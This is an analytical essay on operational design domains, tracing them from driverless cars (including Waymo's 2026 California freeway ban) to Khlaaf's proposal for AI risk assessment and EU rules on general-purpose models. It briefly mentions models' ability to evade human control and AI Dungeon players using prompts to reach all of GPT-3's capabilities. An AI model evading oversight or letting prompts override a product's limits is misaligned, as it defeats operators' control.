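# Operational boundaries for general-purpose AI: why they are hard to define, and whether repeated assessment can keep them current

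## What an operational design domain is and what it is for

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions under which an automated system is designed to work safely. For a driverless taxi, those conditions include the types of road, the weather and the area the car may serve. The idea comes from automated driving, where the engineering association SAE International included it in J3016, its standard vocabulary for the field. Aviation engineers have since adopted it, and in 2023 the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed applying it to AI in general. That proposal is contentious because many AI products now run on general-purpose models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which companies build into many different products.

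After screening 896 academic papers and reading more than 80 policy and standards documents, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that an AI model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while an AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The distinction can matter legally. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, over obscene output, it attributed the fault to the application's own components, not the underlying model. A deployment is narrower than a system and consists of one model version in one configuration, with its tools, permissions, users, environment and responsible owner.

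A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, quote a standard wording that requires the argument to show that the system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". Engineers write an ODD to define that operating environment.

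### What goes into the statement

SAE defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions in which a driving system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to operate. These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. The list is explicitly open-ended, so much of the later work has focused on adding detail to it. The automotive standards body ASAM reproduces the definition from SAE's 2018 and 2021 editions, and the wording is identical in both.

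Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* reviews several attempts to specify ODDs. In 2018 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a framework of testable cases and scenarios, with a taxonomy of conditions drawn from over 50 sources and sample ODDs for particular features, such as automated highway driving. Krzysztof Czarnecki's ontology of the same year has five main areas (road structure, road users, animals, other obstacles and environmental conditions) and is detailed enough to include classes of cloud cover. In 2019 Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik suggested some less obvious entries: traffic laws and social norms, how up to date the available data on roads and infrastructure are, and rare elements such as toll booths and police traffic stops. Of the standards that followed, the British specification BSI PAS 1883 gives a taxonomy, the international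 standard ISO 34503 builds a format for high-level definitions on it, and ASAM's OpenODD is meant to make such definitions machine-readable, chiefly for simulation.

Hawkins finds the overlap between the published lists reassuring, but adds that none of them would guarantee completeness. ASAM considers absolute completeness impossible, since nobody can specify every aspect of an open world beforehand. It asks instead for relative completeness, which means that engineers choose a list of attributes and draw a sharp line between inside and outside the domain for each one. This is a sensible standard, but it sets no boundary for conditions missing from the list.

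Very detailed descriptions become too large to work with, so Hawkins recommends starting with a coarse description and refining only the elements where extra detail turns out to affect the vehicle.

Real ODDs can be very coarse. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, attached its California ODD to *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission. The main entries fit in a small table.

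| Attribute | Waymo's ODD, as California approved it on 21 November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Road type | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads and others, plus parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation in widespread snow or ice on the roadway |
| Time of day | All hours |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento |

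Waymo's limits were once tighter. Its first permit for tests without a safety driver, in 2018, covered highways with speed limits of 65 mph, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). By 2025 the only weather its operational design domain excluded was "widespread" snow and ice. "Widespread" has no defined threshold, so the limit is less sharp than ASAM wants.

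### What engineers use it for

An ODD limits what developers must test. They use it to choose test environments, build simulations, and check whether training and validation data cover the conditions the vehicle will face. If the ODD excludes snow, the developer does not have to show that the car drives well in snow, only that it detects snow and stops. But Hawkins points out that if the ODD omits an important condition, the assurance process may omit it too.

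It also fixes what a safety claim covers. Let x stand for a set of conditions (this road type, this speed, this weather) and let O be the set of all conditions inside the ODD. The claim is then

P(harm | x) ≤ ε for every x in O,

where ε is the level of risk that the developer has stated. For x outside O the developer claims nothing. Conditions outside O may be perfectly safe, and all that is missing is an argument that they are.

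Aviation offers a numerical example. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) treats an ODD as a region in a space of parameters. Its example is a learned component that works during take-off, at speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. If there are too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train the model, the engineers restrict it to altitudes of zero and up, while the component around it keeps the wider range and must handle the lower altitudes by other means. A model and the product containing it can therefore have different boundaries. The upper speed limit may also prove wrong, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Either the designers did not intend to include cargo aircraft, or they missed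 a requirement that would come to light only in operation.

Finally, the ODD determines when the system must give up control. Hawkins asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle detects when the ODD's conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition, typically a stop in a safe place. Waymo makes the same commitment in its filing. A car with nobody at the wheel has only the second option, and it can stop in time only if it detects that it has left the ODD.

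### What an ODD leaves out

People in the field often confuse the ODD with the conditions a vehicle actually meets. ASAM calls those conditions the operational domain, and considers it a misuse of terminology to conflate the two. The ODD is a document, so it does not change when snow starts to fall. If conditions move outside those documented, the vehicle has left its ODD, whether or not it detects the change.

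An ODD records the conditions in which the designers intend a system to work and are ready to defend its use. These may differ from the conditions it can actually handle. A car may cope with light snow that its ODD excludes, or fail in a situation that its ODD includes. Testing has to establish how well the system works within its ODD.

Rules of behaviour are a third matter, though sources differ on whether they belong in an ODD. Fog is a condition that belongs in Waymo's ODD, but the same entry also mentions a rule of behaviour, that the car tends to slow down as fog thickens. Hawkins remarks that some material in Czarnecki's report, such as models of driver behaviour, goes beyond defining the operating environment, yet Koopman and Fratrik include traffic laws and expectations for interaction in their list. Separating conditions from rules is useful mainly for diagnosis. If a car drives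 too fast in fog, an engineer can correct the speed rule or remove fog from the ODD, but only removing fog changes where the safety claim applies.

### Waymo on California's freeways

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which approves the ODDs of driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways. The order restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

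InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the recall notice on six events, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, which Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to review on 20 April. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* places the April and May incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. The committee restricted freeway driving, and on 8 June Waymo's safety board voted for a recall, the trade outlet CBT News reported. The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that a car with the defect could enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed because it wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

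Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) links this incident directly to the ban. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Neither incident caused an injury or collision, but the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department stressed that the construction-zone incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and fixes, in a statement quoted in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026).

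Waymo's ODD included freeways at every speed limit and every hour but had no entry for lanes closed for active construction. The company reserved the right to restrict operations "around certain road features" at its own discretion. Kaakai and colleagues call data like the closed lanes "novelty", meaning points that lie inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the description included one more parameter.

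A good average can hide a missing parameter. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of harm is one in a million on an ordinary freeway trip, but one in a thousand on a trip that meets a closure, and that one trip in a thousand meets one. The average over all freeway trips is then about two in a million. A developer who promised no more than one in 100,000 would meet that limit for "freeways" while exceeding it a hundredfold for "freeways with a closure". Waymo's overall record is compatible with the DMV's order for the same reason. Potter notes that the company claims 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles, but that figure is an average over the whole domain and does not show how the cars behave among road workers at night.

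One could argue that the fault lay in the car's software rather than in the boundary. Road works are an ordinary part of freeways, Waymo had included freeways without exception, and the recall report describes a software failure. On this reading, the claim covered closures and was false for them. I think the recall report supports this reading, at least as far as the software is concerned. On either reading, the remedy in the meantime is to restrict the conditions further, as Hawkins advises developers to do when they cannot demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions.

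Waymo narrowed the domain first, in the spring, and later widened it again. In November the DMV narrowed it for California, and Waymo then also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The DMV removed all freeways, not just closed lanes. It may have had little choice, because a ban on entering construction closures would have relied on the cars to recognise them, an ability that was in doubt, whereas a map is enough to determine whether a car is on a freeway. Before the cars return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Companies can also narrow a domain quickly without an order. In a separate recall, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps across the affected fleet by 20 April 2026, while still developing a permanent remedy.

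### Human descriptions and learned systems

Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, doubt that categories people find natural, such as road type, weather and time of day, are the right ones for a system that has learned from data. They argue that a written description of the operating environment works well in older engineering. A component has a rated temperature range, a simple sensor shows when the temperature leaves it, and a human operator understands the environment in much the same way as the designers did. But a neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the situations in which it performs well need not match the written boundaries. Fog and rain, for instance, are hard for people but may not pose the same challenge to an image classifier, which may fail on something that no person would think to list.

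Ryan and McDermid give two examples. The image-recognition program YOLO v5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle; the software had repeatedly changed its classification of her, losing track of her path each time. They conclude that a tighter ODD, more edge cases and more training data will at best close a few more gaps, and may create false confidence. They propose that engineers keep the human description for design, then probe the trained model to find its actual domain, and build safeguards and detectors around the gaps. They would reserve retraining for severe gaps that cannot be mitigated more effectively in other ways.

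Their short position paper reports no experiment and describes the approach's feasibility as uncertain. Someone would have to translate the model's internal representation back into terms that a safety engineer can use, which is itself hard. The Waymo recall supports their argument only in part. Failing to recognise a construction zone that any driver would see is the kind of mismatch they describe, but giving priority to the wrong hazard is a mistake in deciding what to do. Kaakai and colleagues partly answer the objection by giving the learned component its own ODD, with parameters such as brightness, contrast and blur that are closer to what a camera delivers. Engineers still choose those parameters, though, and can identify a novelty only once they have worked out which parameter was missing.

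Frequent retraining makes these problems worse, because an update can change the model's actual domain while the written one stays the same. Both the written domain and the safety argument then need revision. All these problems arise in systems that do a single job, on roads with published rules, under a regulator that approves the boundary in advance.

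## A proposal to give AI systems an operational design domain

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) set out Khlaaf's proposal to extend ODDs to AI in general. Trail of Bits, the security company where she directed work on machine-learning assurance, published the paper that March, and it has also circulated as a preprint since June 2026. She complained that most audits of algorithms examined a system's general properties without considering its "operational envelope", her term for the operational boundary.

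### The argument

Khlaaf argues that people can assess risk only against stated operating conditions, and that general-purpose models come without any. Such models have so many possible applications, and so many resulting risks, that assessing them as they stand is "intractable". Developers or deployers must therefore set the conditions before assessing each intended use separately.

Khlaaf starts from the way engineers define safety, which she distinguishes from alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's goals match human values. In her view, alignment is a kind of system requirement, a statement of what the system should do, whereas safety concerns the harm a system can cause even when it does what it should. For example, a self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would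 force someone travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Writing that rule requires knowing that the car will share the road.

In the same vocabulary, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Hazard and risk both depend on where the system is used. Software that mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole is dangerous in a clinic, but much less so in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

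Khlaaf developed the point in two submissions to the US government later that year, one to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) and one to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC* (June 2023), Khlaaf wrote that a claim about an AI system may hold only within a stated scope. A month later, Brown and Khlaaf added in *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI* that a claim must be precise enough to falsify. "This classifier misses fewer than 5 percent of melanomas in photographs from this clinic" is precise enough, but "This model is safe" is not.

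### Five categories and a table of hazards

Khlaaf's ODD for AI has five categories, each with a list of subcategories. The table below gives the number of entries at the most detailed level of each list and shows how she fills in the categories for a skin-cancer classifier.

| Category | What assessors record | Entries | Skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which someone uses the system | 17 | Human health |
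| Users and agents | The people who use, build or supervise the system, or whose data it processes | 16 | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system, or of its surroundings, from which harm can arise | 17 | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability and race, because harm often falls unequally | 19 | Race |
| Assets | What an organisation must protect, such as data, computing power and money | 7 | Data |

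The list of users is unusually detailed about supervision. Companies often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without explaining what that person should do, so Khlaaf adopts nine roles from earlier legal scholarship, ranging from correcting the model to being just a "warm body".

To use the categories, assessors first choose an application and a level of detail, such as the system's design or its implementation. They then go through every category and subcategory, including those that do not look risky, and ask what hazards could arise from their interaction. They record each hazard in a table row, with its source, a description, its trigger, an entry for each category and the potential effects. The row also has space for a risk index, the recommended mitigations and a new index for after they are in place. Khlaaf expects specialists in policy, safety, security, engineering and law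 to divide the work.

Two of her other sample rows show the wide range of harms she includes. In one, an invalid number reaches the speed-limit value in a self-driving car's planning software, and the car accelerates out of control. In the other, a worker who labels training data for a marketing system suffers mental distress from reading hateful text. That worker is harmed before the product has any users, which no ODD for a car would cover.

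### The skin-cancer classifier, row by row

In the classifier's row, the hazard is training data that do not properly represent some groups of people. The trigger is using the classifier on non-white skin. The potential effect is a false negative, in which the classifier labels a cancer benign or misses it altogether.

The risk index combines a number for severity with a letter for frequency. The severity levels are 1 (catastrophic), 2 (critical), 3 (major) and 4 (minor). Catastrophic harms include death and permanent total disability. Critical harms include discrimination that may injure someone physically or mentally, and serious errors that affect many people. The frequency levels are A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) and E (improbable). Khlaaf rates the classifier 2B (critical and probable).

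She leaves the mitigation and the second index blank, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier with many additional images of darker skin and finds that it misses far fewer cancers. Frequency might drop from probable to remote, which would change the index from 2B to 2D. Severity would stay at 2 because each missed cancer would do the same damage. If the clinic also had a dermatologist check every negative result, frequency might fall further, but the assessors would have to add rows for the ways that dermatologist could fail.

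If the developer cannot obtain the images, it could instead restrict the classifier to the skin tones in its training data, much as aviation engineers restrict a learned component to altitudes for which they have recordings. That would be a proper ODD limit, and it would lower the risk of a wrong result. But unlike excluding snow from a car's domain, it would deny the tool to the patients whom the hazard concerns.

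Another team could defend a rating of 1B instead, because missed skin cancer can kill and death belongs in severity category 1.

### How many combinations there are

Khlaaf does not work out how many combinations her lists produce, but the multiplication is simple:

17 × 16 × 17 × 19 × 7 = 614,992.

The figure for a single application is 36,176. At ten minutes each, one person would need about three working years to consider them all. She also names five levels at which teams carry out assessments, from product specifications to operation and maintenance. Repeating the exercise at each level would bring the total for one application to 180,880, and every category a deployer adds would multiply it again.

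A sensible team would not assess every combination individually, because many are empty or absurd and can be dismissed in blocks. The team could also look at how subcategories interact two at a time, instead of considering all five categories at once. Within one application there are 1,263 pairs of subcategories from different categories, which would take about five weeks to assess at the same pace. Checking pairs would have been enough to find the skin-cancer hazard, which comes from training data and race, but it could miss a hazard that requires three conditions together.

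The count supports the claim of intractability less directly than it might seem to, because choosing one application out of 17 reduces the work only 17-fold. However, Khlaaf's headings are very broad. "Human health" would include a skin-cancer classifier, a symptom chatbot and a tool for booking appointments, and she wants a separate assessment for each intended use. Facts about a particular product reduce the work further. If only three user roles, five vectors and two assets matter for the clinic's classifier, 570 combinations remain, even with all 19 protected characteristics. That is manageable for one product, but a general-purpose model may have thousands of products built on it.

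In her NTIA submission, Khlaaf wrote that she thought the full assurance process of safety-critical industries would be too rigorous for AI applications that are not mission-critical. She wanted AI rules to follow each sector's existing practice. A poetry app, for example, would then need little or no paperwork, but someone would still have to decide which applications are critical before assessing them.

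### Nobody certifies a generic aircraft

Khlaaf's best-known comparison is with type certification in aviation. Under US rules, the Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. There is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle that might fly, float or drive. She concludes that it would be unproductive to assume that general-purpose models must first be evaluated for every conceivable task. This means a hospital can assess its own classifier without waiting for researchers to settle whether the underlying model is safe in general.

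In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) repeated the comparison for military AI. They argued that evaluators who give a model puzzles and other generic tasks learn little about how a system built on it will perform in command and control or in finding targets. They also repeated the claim that assessing "general" safety is intractable.

The aviation comparison fits finished products better than it fits models. The same US regulations provide type certificates for engines and propellers, and one engine design can power several kinds of aircraft. The engine maker gets the engine approved within set limits, and the aircraft maker must still get the whole aircraft approved. A general-purpose model resembles the engine more than the aircraft, so the comparison allows for assessing both the model and each use. But an engine has one function and a list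 of measurable limits, and nobody has a comparable list for a language model, which is Khlaaf's original complaint.

The computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that developers must assure a general-purpose model independently of any application, then constrain and assure it again once the application is known. They agree that engineers can predict the hazards of a specific function from that function and its environment, but would have to consider every function and every environment for a general-purpose model. They still want the model itself assured because a model used in many products will face more demands than any one of those products, so it should perhaps meet a higher standard, even though that standard is harder to reach.

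### Whether risk always depends on the application

Some risks exist before anyone has chosen an application for a model. A model that can explain how to make a bomb poses that risk whether a bank or a school uses it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) places such risks under "upstream" safety, which also covers a model's ability to evade human control. It distinguishes this from "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a context of use, such as a car's ODD.

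Khlaaf and Myers West reply that people have long worried about the misuse of new technology, and that general evaluations of a model's capabilities do not measure hazards as safety engineers define them. They accept that applying systematic safety thinking to such evaluations can be constructive. But their reply is mostly about classification. Even if the ability to explain bomb-making is not called a hazard, someone still has to test whether the model has it.

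Khlaaf came close to conceding this in her own 2023 submissions. Traditional risk assessment assumes that people know what a system can do and how it fails, and for large language models they did not. She wrote that it may therefore be necessary to evaluate capabilities before assessing risks, although she wanted application-specific benchmarks. Her opening premise is strongest in a narrower form. Assessors need to know the operating conditions to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but they can start looking for dangerous capabilities earlier.

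Setting operating conditions can remove some upstream risks from a particular product. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a medical adviser, which has no need to query its language model about chemical weapons and should be unable to do so. However, the adviser's ODD does not restrict how other customers use the same model.

The premise that general-purpose models have no stated conditions also needs qualification, because many developers publish model cards or system cards that describe intended uses and known limitations. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption is uneven and that most organisations do not systematically list ways people could misuse their systems. The paper treats foreseeable misuse as part of the scope of any assessment. Assessing each intended use separately would leave out such misuse.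 Khlaaf's proposal shares this weakness with product laws built on a provider's intended purpose.

A system may be hard to assess even when its use is well defined. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, warn that general-purpose components are too complex for established assurance methods, which assess safety within a specific context. Safety engineers using a closed model, whose internals they can't inspect, can describe their clinic in full and still know very little about the model. Their paper builds on *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which keeps the engineering rule that safety depends on context but also considers hazards that emerge from a frontier model's capabilities. Considering both seems more promising than relying on context alone.

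### From categories to limits

Khlaaf's categories lack the sharp limits that ASAM asks for in a driving ODD. A clinic could not work out from "human health" or "end user" when to stop using the classifier. Some categories are not operating conditions, since training data are a source of faults and assets are things to protect. The categories are useful for listing hazards thoroughly, but even a complete list of hazards does not define an operational design domain.

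In her defence, Khlaaf calls the taxonomy a baseline and asks deployers to refine it, with the much more detailed driving taxonomy as a model. Her table could also generate limits, although she does not spell out this step. Let H(x) be the set of hazards that can arise under conditions x. The domain O would then contain only the conditions whose hazards are all tolerable after mitigation:

O = {x : the risk index of h after mitigation is tolerable for every h in H(x)}.

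For the classifier, photographs of darker skin would stay outside O until the developer had reduced the 2B to a tolerable level. This procedure would turn the list of hazards into a boundary. It works only if the assessors have found every important hazard and can estimate how often each one occurs.

A later paper, *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025), makes defining an ODD one of two main steps in building such systems. The factors it uses to describe the domain include the physical and digital environment, the region, the type of interaction with users and the complexity of the task. These are closer to operating conditions than Khlaaf's vectors and assets are, but without thresholds they don't set limits either.

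*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the ODD mathematically from data alone, instead of relying on experts to write it, as engineers traditionally have. This could produce a real limit for measurable conditions, such as altitude or image brightness. The method would probably be harder to apply to "journalism" or "social and political advocacy", two of Khlaaf's applications, because neither has an obvious scale.

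### The missing likelihood

A risk index needs a frequency, but Khlaaf's paper leaves estimating likelihood out of scope. She reasonably argues that hardware components fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software fails because of its design, which in machine learning determines only how a model learns, not what it learns. The B in the classifier's 2B is therefore a judgement, and she presents no measurement to support it. Her frequency scale is also coarse. In another example, where a language model produces biased text, "occasional" covers everything from one in a thousand to one in ten.

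Industrial safety standards require more precision. They use safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West give the range as 1 to 10 percent for the lowest level and 0.001 to 0.01 percent for the highest. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it, so an estimate uncertain by a factor of 100 could be wrong by two levels. Khlaaf and Myers West fairly criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for lacking such numbers, but Khlaaf's 2023 table lacks them too.

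Even a rough index helps a team decide which hazards to control first, which is one of the purposes Khlaaf gives it. For a narrow use, people can often measure the frequency. A clinic could run the classifier on several thousand images with confirmed diagnoses and count the missed cancers for each skin tone. Bloomfield and Rushby think that statistically valid testing might be enough for specific functions that need only modest confidence, if its assumptions about the environment hold. They warn, however, that typical AI benchmarks do not meet that standard. The clinic example supports Khlaaf's conclusion, because the clinic can collect a representative sample only after it has decided where and on whom it will use the classifier.

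Another possible starting point is probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method for estimating how likely accidents are. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a taxonomy that includes hazards from a model's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and its affordances, meaning the tools, permissions and access that determine what it can do. Affordances are a useful addition because Khlaaf's five categories don't cover them separately. Without them, a model that can only suggest a prescription could get the same entry as one that can issue it.

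Assessors who know the frequency must still decide what is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that human performance could serve as a guide, but note that society may tolerate fewer failures from AI than from people. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure, at least for defence, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They want elected representatives, regulators and the public to set thresholds, following the precedent of nuclear power. They accept that this could take years or decades. In 2023 Khlaaf had accepted that businesses could decide for low-harm applications. Until someone sets a threshold for medical classifiers, nobody can tell whether reducing the index from 2B to 2D is enough.

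### After release

Khlaaf writes that ODDs are meant for a system's entire life cycle, but her paper concentrates on risk assessment. Assessors mitigate the hazards, recalculate the index and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains and the system is ready for deployment. The paper has no rules for what happens after that, including which events should prompt a review of the table, how soon it should happen and who is responsible for it.

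Her method could accommodate such a rule with little change. If the clinic bought new cameras, assessors could enter this as a trigger event, rate the affected hazards again and narrow the domain if the index had risen. Monitoring and maintenance are already among her vectors, so a failure to monitor can have its own row. In her NTIA submission, Khlaaf also called for compliance with existing standards throughout a system's life cycle. This approach might work reasonably well for a clinic whose classifier never changes.

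Keeping assessments current is harder for companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model, because the supplier may decide when the model changes. An update can change how often each hazard in the table occurs. A company with 20 assessed uses and a model that changed every month would have to do 240 reassessments a year if each update required reassessing every use.

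## Why a list of intended uses does not bound a general-purpose model

Khlaaf's rule requires a separate assessment of every use. A developer could try to avoid most of that work by publishing a list of intended uses, testing the model on those and treating the list as the model's operational boundary. This approach, which resembles one used in product-safety law, suits a skin-cancer classifier reasonably well. It does not suit a general-purpose model, because people can describe the same use broadly or narrowly and the developer often cannot tell whether a particular use is on the list.

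### Purpose, task, use case and context

People often use these four terms interchangeably. Suppose a hospital translates its discharge instructions with a language model.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What the system does with an input | Turn an English text into Spanish | Anyone who sees the input and output |
| Use case | A task that particular people carry out for a particular end | Tell patients how to take their medicine at home | The hospital |
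| Context | The circumstances in which the use takes place | How ill the patients are, and whether a bilingual nurse checks the text | The staff on the ward |
| Purpose | What someone states the system is for | "Translation", or "general assistance" | Whoever makes the statement |

In EU law, the provider of an AI system, roughly the company that puts it on the market, defines the system's "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the AI Act's definition of the term, which covers the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in instructions, marketing and technical documents.

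Stating an intended purpose does not stop users from doing something else. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) points to a similar gap in human work, where field studies have repeatedly found that workers do more than the task their employer prescribed.

### Four things a boundary could refer to

A boundary is useful only if someone can check which side a case falls on. Evaluators can usually do this for a system built for one task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a system has a defined range of inputs and a known objective. Evaluators can measure its errors against correct answers, and another team can reproduce the result. A general-purpose model has no such objective, so its developer would have to draw the boundary in terms of uses, users, inputs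 or settings.

The uses of a general-purpose model are open-ended. Wang and colleagues mention hiring, lending, children's stories, legal drafting and computer code, which raise different concerns but can all run on the same model. It is also hard for an outsider to tell what a model is being used for. A request to rank five CVs looks the same whether it comes from a recruiter or from a lecturer preparing a class on recruitment.

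Developers also know little about their users. They may know who holds an account, but not whether that person is a doctor or a worried parent. If another company has built a product on the model, the developer may know only that company. If people can download the model and run it themselves, the developer may not know they exist.

Inputs are easier to observe, at least when the model runs on the developer's own servers. But a request of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^250 forms. A car's camera can also produce an astronomical number of images, but engineers can describe those images with a few measurements, such as brightness and blur, that bear on how well the software will perform. Text has no comparably short list of measurements that a developer could use to predict when an answer is likely to cause harm.

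The harm an error can do depends on where the output is used. A mistranslated dose is a minor error in a language class but may poison a patient at home. The hospital knows that the translation is for a patient, but the developer sees only the text.

A developer cannot bound a general-purpose model by listing its uses, but the list can still define what the developer claims. For example, a developer can test translation between English and Spanish, publish the error rate and vouch for it. But the model normally keeps answering when a user moves from a listed use to an unlisted one, whereas a driverless car must stop when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

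Building a narrow product on a general-purpose model does not necessarily limit what users can do with the model. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The game had one purpose, but players found that typing certain prompts into its open text box gave them access to all of GPT-3's capabilities.

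### The granularity problem

Suppose a company uses a language model to translate messages on a social-media platform. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask whether the use case is "social media", "translation" or just "next-token prediction", the step-by-step guessing of text by which language models work. All three descriptions are accurate, but how general the system looks depends on which one is used. It looks very general if the use case is "social media", although by that reasoning basic software such as encryption would be even more general. Calling the use case "next-token prediction" makes the system look narrow, even though that description fits almost everything a language model does.

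Counting tasks has the same problem. Uuk and colleagues discuss a proposal to call a system general-purpose if it can foreseeably carry out a minimum number of tasks, such as ten, from an official EU list. No such list existed, so they looked at possible models for one. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements but also groups work into 300 broader activities. On the longer list, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate tasks. A modest tool for economists might pass the threshold on one list and fall far short of it on the other. Either list would also need constant updating, since new products create new tasks.

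Companies have had trouble applying such definitions to themselves. In a survey that Uuk and colleagues cite, 45 percent of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft AI Act, and another 13 percent were unsure.

How a use is described also affects safety claims. "Translation" is short and easy to understand, but it covers both restaurant menus and consent forms for surgery, much as "freeways" in Waymo's ODD covered both open lanes and construction closures. "Translation of discharge instructions into Spanish, checked by a bilingual nurse" is specific enough to test. But a list at that level of detail would never end, and its entries would be harder for the developer to check, since the developer could not verify that the nurse was there.

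Lawyers and regulators have disagreed about which models are too narrow to count as general-purpose. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, suggested in a preliminary document that a model capable only of coding was too narrow. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, object that code runs in finance, healthcare, defence and critical infrastructure, so a coding model can affect them all. They would reserve "narrow" for functions such as correcting syntax or completing code within one programming language and one domain. They are right about the risks, but they shrink the category by describing a model's functions more finely, and someone else could describe them more finely still.

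El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer to count the services that outside users can request through a system's programming interface, though they admit this is not fully rigorous. Counting works best for software with a fixed set of services. A chatbot may offer a single function, "send a message", through which users can ask for anything.

### How EU law came to treat models separately

The AI Act was first drafted around systems' intended purposes, an approach that *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces to product-safety law. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 imposed its main safety requirements on "high-risk" systems, and whether a system was high-risk depended partly on its intended purpose. But OpenAI had released GPT-3, which had no intended purpose, ten months earlier. The Council and the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose AI while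 revising the proposal, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this omission harder to ignore. Boine and Rolnick, writing while negotiations continued, said that adding such rules to a purpose-based law was like fitting a square peg into a round hole.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) summarizes the final Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", which again raises the question of how to count tasks. The European Commission avoids counting them by using computing power as a guide. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The AI Office's preliminary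 figure was 10^22. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

Hacker and Holweg consider such thresholds crude but useful, because a company can tell fairly easily which side it is on. The thresholds provide a checkable limit on who has legal duties, but they do not identify the conditions in which a model works safely.

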